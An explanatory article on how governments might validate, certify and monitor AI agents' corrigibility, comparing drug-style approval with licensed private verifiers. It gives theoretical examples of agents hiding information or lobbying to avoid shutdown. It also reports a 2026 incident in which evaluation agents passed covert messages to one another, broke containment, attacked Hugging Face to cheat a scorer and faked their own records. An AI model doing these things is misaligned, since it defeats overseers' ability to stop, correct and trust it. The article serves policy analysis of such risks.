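# Government validation and monitoring of AI agents' corrigibility

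## What corrigibility is and why governments are asked to check it

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let the people responsible for it stop, correct or modify it, without resisting or deceiving them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to AI research when the machines it concerned did not yet exist. Companies now run AI agents that act on files, accounts and other people's computers with little supervision, and proposals have followed for governments to check agents' corrigibility before and during use.

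An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. For example, an agent can place an order, rather than just describe how to place one as a chatbot would. It consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained program that reads and produces text, including decisions about what to do next. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, the harness determines which actions the agent can take.

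Suppose a hospital hands its purchasing to such an agent. The hospital rents the model from an AI developer. A software vendor wrote the harness, which gives the model access to the stock records, an email account, the suppliers' ordering sites and a bank account from which it can pay up to $50,000 a week. The agent's task is to keep the wards supplied at the lowest cost. The head of purchasing and the finance director are its principals, meaning the people whose instructions and corrections it should accept.

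Any check has to cover the harness as well as the model. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported on an evaluation of how readily a model would break into computer infrastructure during a security test. The model's propensity to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when researchers ran it in the production harness, with the standing instructions that customers' versions carry. These figures are preliminary and come from the company itself, but if they are even roughly right, the hospital learns fairly little about its purchasing agent from a good result for the bare model, and a vendor who rewrites the harness has in effect delivered a different agent.

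### The conditions

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. To make the problem small enough to analyse, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions. For the hospital they come to this:

1. When a principal orders a stop, the agent stops.
2. The agent does nothing to prevent the order. It does not hide an overpayment so that the finance director sees no reason to step in.
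3. The agent does nothing to provoke the order either.
4. Any agent that it creates, say a helper to chase late deliveries, also obeys a stop.
5. Otherwise it does its job.

The agent is required to do its job because a program that does nothing would meet all the other requirements. Soares and colleagues also give a broader definition that covers every kind of correction. It adds two requirements that a test of the shutdown button would not cover: the agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.

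Their paper refers to programmers and creators. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, writes instead of "authorized parties", and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, of a human overseer whose instructions the agent follows without inappropriately influencing that person. The wording matters more for a regulator than for a theorist, because the purchasing agent's developer, vendor and hospital may disagree about whether it should stop. Someone has to decide whose order counts before anyone can test whether the agent obeys it.

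*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows in a simple game that a corrigible agent can do net harm and that an agent can do net good without being corrigible. For example, a purchasing agent that orders the wrong saline all week is still perfectly corrigible if it halts the moment someone tells it to, but its principals have to notice the mistake first.

### Why an agent might resist a stop

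An agent may resist being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose the purchasing agent scores 10 for completing the month's orders and 0 if someone stops it first, and there is a 30% chance that the finance director will stop it. If the agent leaves her alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Suppose it can also prevent her from intervening by hiding an invoice, but the extra effort lowers its final score from 10 to 9. Hiding the invoice guarantees a score of 9, so an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score will hide it.

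Rewarding the agent for stopping can fix this, but only if the reward is the right size. With these numbers, the agent does best by leaving the director alone if the reward is between about 6.7 and 10. Below that range, it still does better by hiding the invoice. Above it, the agent gains by making her stop it. At a reward of 12, for example, leaving her alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, while an agent that can make her stop it for certain, perhaps by ordering something outrageous, gets 12. This is why the conditions forbid provoking the stop order as well as preventing it. The range also narrows as the agent loses less reward by hiding the invoice, and if it lost none, only a reward of exactly 10 would remove the incentive to interfere.

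Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both failures, and likewise find that the reward for shutting down must equal what the agent could have earned by carrying on. They did not find a design that met all five conditions. Holtman and Nayebi have since published designs with proofs, under their own assumptions. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building agents whose aim is to be shut down. Goldstein considers the risk that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest, on the grounds that an agent with access to its own off-button will simply press it.

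Holtman's simulation of a car factory shows a subtler case. The agent running the factory scores 2 points for each petrol car it builds until the public turns against petrol and presses a button. After that, a petrol car scores −2 and an electric car scores 1. The factory makes ten cars in each time step, and people press the button at the end of the sixth step if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can also give up one car in a step to lobby for a later press. It loses 2 points by doing so, and gains 10 for each full step of delay.

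When the button was pressed, the agent switched to electric cars at once, so an inspector who pressed it and watched what happened next would have recorded full compliance. But whenever the agent had any lobbying power, it spent some of its capacity on delaying the press. When a single act of lobbying delayed the press by at least one and a half steps, the button was never pressed within the factory's 25 steps.

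This argument may not apply to every agent on sale today, because it assumes a system that maximises a score and is capable enough to think of interfering. Soares and colleagues note that simple programs are easy to switch off, and Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car with an emergency switch that nothing under the car's control can damage. The difficulty begins when an agent can acquire new ways of acting on the world, which for a sufficiently advanced agent may take no more than an internet connection. The theory gives a reason to look for resistance, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular agent resists. Experiments so far have found shutdown resistance in some leading models.

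### Disposition, capability and authority

Public debate about "kill switches" often conflates corrigibility, stop capability and legal authority. Corrigibility is a disposition of the agent. A stop capability is the technical means of halting the agent whatever its disposition. For a hospital's agent, this might be a bank's ability to freeze the agent's account within a minute. Legal authority determines who may use those means and on what grounds.

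Each can exist without the others. Homeland Security Newswire says an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stand down and checks that they have stopped acting and lost access to its systems. The drill is sensible, but it mostly measures stop capability, because an agent that would have resisted if it had found a way could still pass.

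Soares and colleagues argue that an agent's desire to resist shutdown matters even if the off switch works. They call it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a capable enough agent may find a gap that its designers missed. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory. He argues that because nobody can yet guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should rely on permissions and outside controls that work without its cooperation. The two approaches are compatible as engineering, and a careful hospital would want both. But a government following the first would check how the agent behaves when it could get away with resisting, while one following Perez would check who holds the passwords to the outside controls.

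People can dispute who has the authority to shut down an AI system even when the shutdown works. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The argument that followed was about who may order such a stop and on what evidence, and nobody suggested that the models had resisted.

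### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Perez and Homeland Security Newswire both base their case for better ways to stop agents on an event from the following month. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The company ran tens of thousands of agents in closed environments with its usual safeguards off. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used an internal research model that was trained for persistence and that OpenAI never intended to release.

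From 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in the folder names of an internal software store. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet through flaws in the same store and found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of them joined an attack that gained deep access to its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

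The attack is weaker evidence about corrigibility than it first appears, because neither OpenAI's chronology nor that of Wijk and colleagues includes an order to stop that an agent refused. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents went silent at once, and the investigators think an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. At least one attributed the errors to an overloaded service, so its waiting is hard to interpret as deference. Perez cites the incident as proof that agents now act strategically outside the laboratory to avoid being stopped, but that claim goes further than either chronology supports.

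The agents did worse on the wider definition. They found gaps in their containment and exploited them instead of reporting them. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined anyway. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. It is debatable whether deceiving a scorer counts as deceiving the people who rely on it, but the distinction would matter little to a principal who depended on those records.

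The clearest failure to stop was by OpenAI's staff rather than its agents. On 27 June, eleven days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, although OpenAI had the means and the right to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It reported that all work on that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then shut down one more version that it had since found on 29 July.

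Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same month. Perez mentions the bill and the incident but does not say that one led to the other, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

### Validation, certification and monitoring

A government check could include any or all of validation, certification and monitoring. Validation means gathering evidence, before deployment, that an agent has the required property. For the purchasing agent, a tester might connect it to a dummy bank account, order it to stop halfway through a large payment, and check whether it complies and whether it tried beforehand to prevent the order. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that such evidence meets a standard. Monitoring means checking after deployment that the agent still has the property, since it may lose it when the developer updates the model or the hospital connects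 the agent to the pharmacy's system. A hospital could validate its agent without having it certified. If a certified agent is not monitored, its certificate is evidence only of how it behaved when it was tested.

The case for giving this work to a public body, rather than leaving it to developers and their customers, starts with the fact that outsiders can bear the harm while the developer holds the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. The outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and praised the access they got, but they were there by invitation. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and the agreed terms excluded how well its safeguards had worked. A hospital buying an AI purchasing agent would be in a much weaker position to ask questions than the investigators were.

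As of early October 2026, no government is known to certify corrigibility as such. The closest thing to a systematic check of this is Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, although it looked for rules on stopping AI systems, not certificates of corrigibility. He found binding stop requirements in only seven. The best known, in the EU's AI Act, says that people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A vendor can meet this requirement by showing that the system can be stopped, without showing how the agent behaves before anyone tries to stop it, when it could still keep them from trying.

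## The case for a public agency that approves agents before release

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, such as a new medicine, until a government body has accepted the evidence for it. If the rule covered corrigibility, the vendor of the hospital's purchasing agent would have to show, before the first sale, that the agent lets the head of purchasing and the finance director stop and correct it. The argument for requiring approval has three premises: a failure of corrigibility may be irreversible, developers gain by releasing early, and buyers cannot judge corrigibility for themselves.

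### Why the check should come before the sale

Governments often deal with a faulty product after the sale, by ordering a repair or a recall. Both remedies require that the product can be corrected, so they are unreliable for an agent that resists correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), in his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, described how a capable system with a badly specified objective could prevent humans from interfering, acquire resources and deceive people about its intentions. Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a system would do this because, as Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a real-world test for the worst failures could itself cause irreversible harm.

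This premise is much weaker for the hospital's agent than for the systems Russell has in mind. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, and a supplier may take back the wrong saline. The premise is stronger if the agent can copy itself to other computers, or if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Russell considers it essentially impossible to police the spread of software.

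A developer can have an incentive to release an agent too early when outsiders would bear most of the damage from an accident. Suppose a new agent would earn its developer $2 million a week, and twelve more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would cost $24 million in sales and prevent an expected $50 million of damage, so the testing is worth doing. But if outsiders bear nine-tenths of the damage, testing saves the developer only $5 million, and the developer does better to release at once. Voluntary promises may not change this much. Russell told the senators that the commitments AI companies made in July 2023 listed several unacceptable behaviours, but that the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

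The hospital can't easily protect itself by choosing an agent carefully. It can watch the agent place orders for a week, but an agent that would hide an invoice to avoid being stopped may look just like one that wouldn't. Russell called large language models black boxes because people can inspect their internals but largely cannot understand them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that companies deploying a model may also lack the developer's expertise and access to proprietary information.

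None of these premises is enough alone. If buyers' ignorance were the only problem, the government could make vendors publish their test results. If the only problem were that developers' agents harmed other people, courts could make the developers pay compensation. Prior approval becomes attractive when the damage could exceed anything the developer can pay, or when no payment would put it right. The case therefore depends heavily on irreversible harm, and it is weakest for the agents least likely to cause such harm, which a rule requiring approval for every agent would also cover. Approval need not replace the other remedies, since Carpenter and Ezell observe that it coexists with liability and self-regulation in many industries.

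### Red lines and removal from the market

Russell starts from the principle that a provider must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. He writes of systems that cannot pass: "If that's not possible, so be it." He notes that governments already apply this principle to sandwiches, medicines, aviation and nuclear power.

Russell called for a new federal agency with the power to write its own rules, since Congress could not pass laws fast enough to keep up with the technology. Providers would need a licence and would have to register their systems, and possibly their large training runs. He did not think this had to be onerous, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

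The rules would be what Fortune (2023) called a series of red lines. For technical safety, Russell said a system must not replicate itself or break into other computer systems. He would also bar systems that defame real people or give guidance on biological and chemical weapons. A system that crossed a line would leave the market immediately, and its provider might pay a fine. According to FedScoop (2023), he wanted the government to be able to force an unwilling company to recall its system.

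The behaviours he named do not include resistance to correction. The nearest is a "termination obligation", which requires the provider to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down the system and all its copies, and to use it on detecting something like self-replication. A vendor could provide this even for an agent that would have hidden the invoice. An agency would have to add its own red line to check corrigibility.

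The Hugging Face attack would have crossed Russell's line on break-ins. But it came mostly from an unreleased research model, so an agency that approved only products would have had no product to approve or withdraw. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should start earlier, with large training runs or the operation of big data centres. That would cover more of the danger, but it would also put officials inside the research process.

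Russell acknowledged that nobody knows how to write a criterion that excludes only the systems that threaten human existence, and that there is no accepted safe design a regulator could require, as there is for standard nuclear reactors. He regarded his red lines as necessary for safety but did not claim they were sufficient.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

In September 2025, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who were the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee when it heard Russell, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and implementation details. Anyone who deployed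 a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The Department's testers would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". They would attack its safeguards as a skilled adversary might and, where feasible, bring in independent assessors. Two kinds of incident, scheming and loss of control, bear on corrigibility. Under the bill, a system schemes if it acts to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true objectives or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Any one of seven conditions is enough for a "loss-of-control scenario", including that the system subverts oversight or shutdown, behaves contrary to its instructions, or operates beyond its intended scope.

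Failed attempts also count, which suits corrigibility because a purchasing agent that tried and failed to hide an invoice would still be recorded. The second definition is less suitable because it is so broad. A purchasing agent that orders the wrong saline against instructions meets the bill's test for loss of control, even if it is perfectly corrigible. A programme that only collects data can sort such cases afterwards, but a regulator that used the definition as a pass mark would fail agents for ordinary mistakes. The bill also refers to "designers or operators" without ranking them, so it does not settle whose order takes priority when the vendor and the hospital disagree.

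Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing whose results the regulator uses to decide whether the firm may proceed. The U.S. Senate bill would require testing but would not make release depend on the results. A developer that handed over everything could do terribly in the tests and still release the model the next day. Congress would get evidence and a plan from the Secretary of Energy, who would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements within 360 days of enactment, then update the advice every year until the programme expired after seven years. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and no power of regulatory oversight, but expects the duty to supply information, backed by fines, to grow into active regulation.

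The bill had not become law by mid-September 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, citing the recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms". House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump had dismissed the need for federal rules.

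Two other proposals in Congress would do less, and neither would make release depend on a regulator's consent. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the ATOMIC Act would have the Department of Energy test for nuclear dangers, including deceptive behaviour, and would cover only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft that would fund a federal centre to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards.

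### Which agents should need approval

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt some capable agents. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the bill would not cover a purchasing agent built on it, however much money the agent handled. He also argues that training computation is the wrong thing to measure, because agents increasingly get their abilities from computation they do while working on a task. Measuring that computation has problems too. For example, an agent can store the results of a long calculation to reuse later or pass to another agent.

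His alternative is to regulate how long an agent may act on its own. The developer or deployer would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take without asking and the maximum number it may take before a person steps in, and would submit evidence that shorter runs are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. The limit would be extended step by step, with an agent allowed to take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk of catastrophe. Only actions that affect the outside world need count, so the purchasing agent could think for any length of time but might have to stop for review after its fortieth email, order or payment.

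The rule is easy to apply, but it rests on less evidence than it seems to. If the agent has 20 possible actions, there are 3.2 million sequences of five and about 10 trillion sequences of ten, so in practice testers can try only a sample rather than "all" of them. A scheme that needs ten actions also can't succeed in a run of nine. Testers might notice its early steps, or they might mistake them for ordinary purchasing.

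Osogami would count the actions of agents that work together jointly, but he admits he has no solution for agents that come to collaborate by chance. The Hugging Face attack shows how serious that gap could be. He also leaves open how to make sure an agent halts at its limit. One of his suggestions is to build the limit into the agent's own objective, as in Goldstein's shutdown-seeking agents, but then the safeguard depends on the disposition the regulator is trying to check. Putting the counter in the harness, where the agent cannot alter it, would avoid this problem. It would not make the agent corrigible, but it would shorten the time a badly behaved agent can act before someone looks at its work.

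Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure the disposition more directly. They define "agency" as a system's tendency to pursue goals on its own and treat it as separate from intelligence. It has three traits: how rigidly the system holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. For each trait, they would use multi-step scenarios to train a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads the trait from the model's internal activity. Engineers could then strengthen or weaken the trait by shifting that activity along the direction the probe identifies. Regulators would require tests before deployment to show that an agent stays controllable and within a set limit on agency under adversarial conditions. They could set stricter limits for sensitive uses and an absolute ceiling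 for all agents.

An agent would find it harder to fool this approach, which reads its internals, than a test of its behaviour. But the sliders are still a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that they need empirical validation. The traits also may not identify corrigibility. A good purchasing agent should persist when a supplier ignores its emails and give up at once when the finance director tells it to. A single persistence score would not distinguish these cases unless the scenarios separated obstacles from orders. The hospital's vendor, which only rents the model, may have no access to its internals, so the regulator would need the developer's help.

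### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the kind of approval that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medicines would suit the most capable AI models. They explain why it makes firms produce evidence. A firm left to itself stops testing once it is satisfied, but a regulator with a veto usually requires more evidence, so the firm runs more experiments and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Those experiments account for most of the cost of approval. The veto also gives a company with several medicines in development good reason to keep the regulator's trust, because drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months would be in a similar position.

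The product is harder to define for an AI agent than for a drug. A medicine is a molecule, and thousands of patients take the same one. An AI model can behave differently after further training or in a new harness, and it isn't obvious which changes create a new product. This also makes experience harder to pool, because an incident at one hospital is weak evidence about another whose vendor wrote different instructions. Supporters can answer that the law can help define the product. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug law did so with categories such as the "Investigational New Drug". A statute could treat a particular model, harness and set of permissions as one product, and Osogami's filing already partly does this. That seems to me a workable legal definition, but it means many more products would need approval.

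Unknown harms are harder to deal with. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have long experience of measuring it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, and testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testing for corrigibility partly avoids this problem, because a tester need not foresee every harm to check whether people could step in and correct the agent. But nobody can list all the ways an agent might resist correction either, as the lobbying by Holtman's factory agent showed.

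A regulator that knows everything about the original model may still never see a version that someone has altered, stolen or downloaded. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that data centre owners could help to detect large training runs because these need a lot of computing power, but a modification that needs little would not show up this way. Russell proposes that computer chips check software before running it. At first, chips would run only programs with an authorised producer's digital signature, and later, only programs with a proof of safety. Few factories make advanced chips, which gives governments a point of control, though Russell concedes that the change would be a huge undertaking. Until then, approval will work better for models that stay on the developer's computers, like the hospital's rented one, than for models anyone can download.

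Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, though they could develop as regulators learn from lighter rules and as testing improves. They also warn that gradual learning may come too late if the worst risks arrive first, a point that supporters of early approval can use. Russell argues on similar grounds that it is better to prepare now and find there was plenty of time than to prepare too late. Osogami answers the complaint that approval would slow the spread of autonomous agents by saying that the slowdown is intended.

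### The purchasing agent's application

Suppose a regulator like this existed and the hospital's vendor applied to it. In drug regulation, the applicant is the product's sponsor, which need not be the firm that discovered it. Likewise, the vendor could apply while the developer supplied confidential information about the model. The numbers that follow are invented.

The dossier would identify the exact versions of the model, the harness and the standing instructions. It would name and rank the principals, so that the agent stops when the finance director tells it to, even if the head of purchasing tells it to carry on. It would list the permitted actions: reading stock records, emailing approved suppliers, placing orders and paying up to $50,000 a week. Creating other agents would not be on the list. The vendor would propose a limit of 40 external actions between reviews, support it with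 records from runs of up to 39, and show that the bank can freeze the agent's account within a minute.

The testers would order the agent to stop halfway through a payment. They would also plant an overpayment that would certainly make the finance director intervene if she saw it, and check whether the agent hides it. They would test whether the agent tries to get itself stopped when stopping is rewarded more than working, and whether it reports a broken spending control or exploits it. They would run all these tests on the complete product.

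Suppose an agent resists in none of 300 trials. Even if the trials are independent and resemble real use, the true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If 200 hospitals each gave one stop order a week, a 1% rate would mean about 100 resisted orders a year. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without resistance. Testers could feasibly run that many trials on software, though not on patients, but the results would apply to real use only if the agent behaves in the tests as it does at work.

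The regulator might therefore approve the agent with conditions. For the first six months, the agent could spend up to $10,000 a week and take up to 20 external actions between reviews. The bank would keep its own payment records, out of the agent's reach, and the hospital would have three days to report any order the agent resisted. Someone would have to enforce these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

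The approval would also have to state which changes reopen it:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The vendor repeats all the tests before switching |
| The vendor rewrites the harness or standing instructions | The vendor repeats the stop and concealment tests |
| The hospital connects the agent to the pharmacy's system | The vendor files the new actions and tests them |
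| The hospital wants a higher spending or action limit | The vendor submits the record at the lower limit |
| A new finance director takes over | The hospital updates the list of principals |
| An approved supplier changes its prices | None |

Model updates cause the most trouble. If 400 approved products run on the same model, one update reopens 400 approvals, and the developer may want to retire the old version before the regulator has finished. OpenAI's preliminary figures suggest that the harness matters too much for the regulator to test the model once and ask each vendor only about its harness. The regulator would have to repeat much of the work for each product or accept weaker assurance about the agents that hospitals use.

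## The case for licensed private verifiers working to public standards

A regulator that cannot test every purchasing agent itself could license private firms to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this a regulatory market in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). The government decides what result it wants, and competing licensed verifiers work out how to test for it. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and in autumn 2026 she was one of four outside experts who advised California on a similar scheme.

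### How a regulatory market would work

For the hospital's purchasing agent, the scheme might run like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that purchasing agents resist fewer than one stop order in 10,000.
2. It licenses several verifiers, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The agent's vendor has to engage a verifier, but can choose which one.
4. The verifier turns the outcome into tests and technical requirements. One verifier might plant overpayments and see whether the agent hides them. Another might read the model's internal activity, or insist that the bank keep its own payment records.
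5. As long as the vendor meets its verifier's requirements, the government treats it as complying with the law. A vendor without a verifier faces penalties.
6. The government checks whether each verifier's customers really achieve the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licence if they don't.

Under approval regulation, officials examine each agent, whereas in a regulatory market they examine the verifiers, of which there would probably be far fewer. Hadfield's examples of outcomes include self-driving cars having fewer accidents than human drivers, and a model making it no easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. None of the examples concerns corrigibility.

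Of the existing bodies Hadfield describes, the closest to a licensed private verifier is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve those rules and oversees how FINRA enforces them. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission does not judge it by outcomes. FINRA is therefore evidence that a government can supervise a private regulator, but not that competition between private regulators works.

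Hadfield also proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models with the government and creating a separate register for agents. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. The hospital's software might check the registration each time it called the model, so suspending the registration after a failed verification could end most legal use within hours. But suspension would depend on buyers complying, so it would not stop an agent that had already copied itself to a computer whose owner ignored the register.

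### Why use private firms

Hadfield's reasons concern expertise, speed and money. Most knowledge about advanced models sits inside the companies that build them. A government can buy a car and crash it, but academic researchers can't afford to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to experiment on, since training alone costs tens of millions of dollars. Testers who can only send prompts to a finished model see only part of how it behaves, and they can't tell which filters the company has added or whether the company has changed the model since the test.

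This argument supports compulsory access more than it supports private testers. The US Senate's testing bill would let the Department of Energy demand code and weights, and a public agency with that power could see as much as any private verifier. The agency would still need staff who could interpret what they saw, and Hadfield thinks private firms can pay for such people more easily.

Speed is a better reason to use private firms. A statute that prescribed particular shutdown tests would soon be out of date, and an agency may need months to change its rules. A verifier could write a new test the same week a developer released a new model. Verifiers could also share work that would overwhelm a single regulator. If 400 approved products ran on one model and five verifiers divided them equally, each would have 80 to retest after an update, and the vendors would pay for the retesting.

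Only the argument about money depends on having a market. Reliable tests for many AI risks do not exist yet, and Hadfield expects that inventing them will take a lot of capital and talent. Politicians control an agency's budget, but verifiers could charge fees, and for-profit verifiers could also raise money from investors. Competition would reward firms that found cheaper or more informative tests.

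Governments can use private verifiers without reducing public control. Hadfield objects that AI companies and industry standard-setting bodies now largely decide how much risk is acceptable. In a regulatory market, the government would set the acceptable level of risk, and verifiers would decide only how to meet it. These roles are harder to separate for corrigibility than for car accidents. Suppose the purchasing agent finishes a payment before obeying a stop order because it judges that a half-completed payment would cause trouble. A verifier writing a test has to decide whether this counts as resistance, and that decision sets part of the standard.

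### What California and Illinois have enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that provide for verifiers but do not create a market for them. SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires AI companies to use these firms (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), so the hospital's vendor and the developer of its model could choose not to hire one.

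SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verifiers, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. To qualify, a verifier must demonstrate expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. It must then report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency made its first designation on the last permitted day, the first report would arrive in 2029. Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up work on both laws.

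A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit, one of compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". A compliance audit could easily amount to a check of paperwork. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and managing safety incidents. An auditor could confirm that a company had published and followed its framework without ever ordering a model to stop. If the framework included shutdown tests, the auditor could at least check that they took place. An assessment against a safety standard could test corrigibility directly, but only if the standard covers corrigibility, which the working groups have yet to add.

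An early version of SB 813 was much closer to Hadfield's scheme. The state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications and withdraw the certificate from any that fell short. Each body would have needed a plan for reducing several serious risks, including model autonomy and "exfiltration", which includes a model escaping the computers meant to hold it. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

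That presumption would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but it would have protected a developer with a lenient certifier as much as one with a strict certifier. Neither the certificates nor the presumption appears in the digest of the final law, so the law does not require developers to hire a verifier or protect them in court if they do. Some may hire one anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will accept outside monitors.

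Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a July review of American AI policy, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. This guarantees auditors a market, which California's laws do not. But an audit of the model would not cover the harness that the hospital's vendor wrote for it. And if the developer updates its model every two months, five of the year's six versions might go into use without an audit. The audits will also show whether a model is corrigible only if auditors run it and try to correct it, rather than just review the company's account of its own safety work.

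Federal law could override both states' laws. According to Mondaq, the House's draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, although it also proposes third-party audits.

### California's proposal for compulsory verification

Later in September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how California could require independent verification. They answered in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and the four experts, including Hadfield.

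Under the recommendations, California would write baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and assess models continually, with sufficient access to them. The verifiers would give state regulators their findings unredacted, whether or not the company liked them. In Wijk and colleagues' investigation, by contrast, OpenAI could redact non-public information.

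According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), verification would cover training and development as well as deployment. This would be an advantage because it would include unreleased research models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But none of the governor's listed proposals would require a verifier's approval before a release. The state would have other powers, including the power to order an emergency shutdown, but verifiers would mainly provide information.

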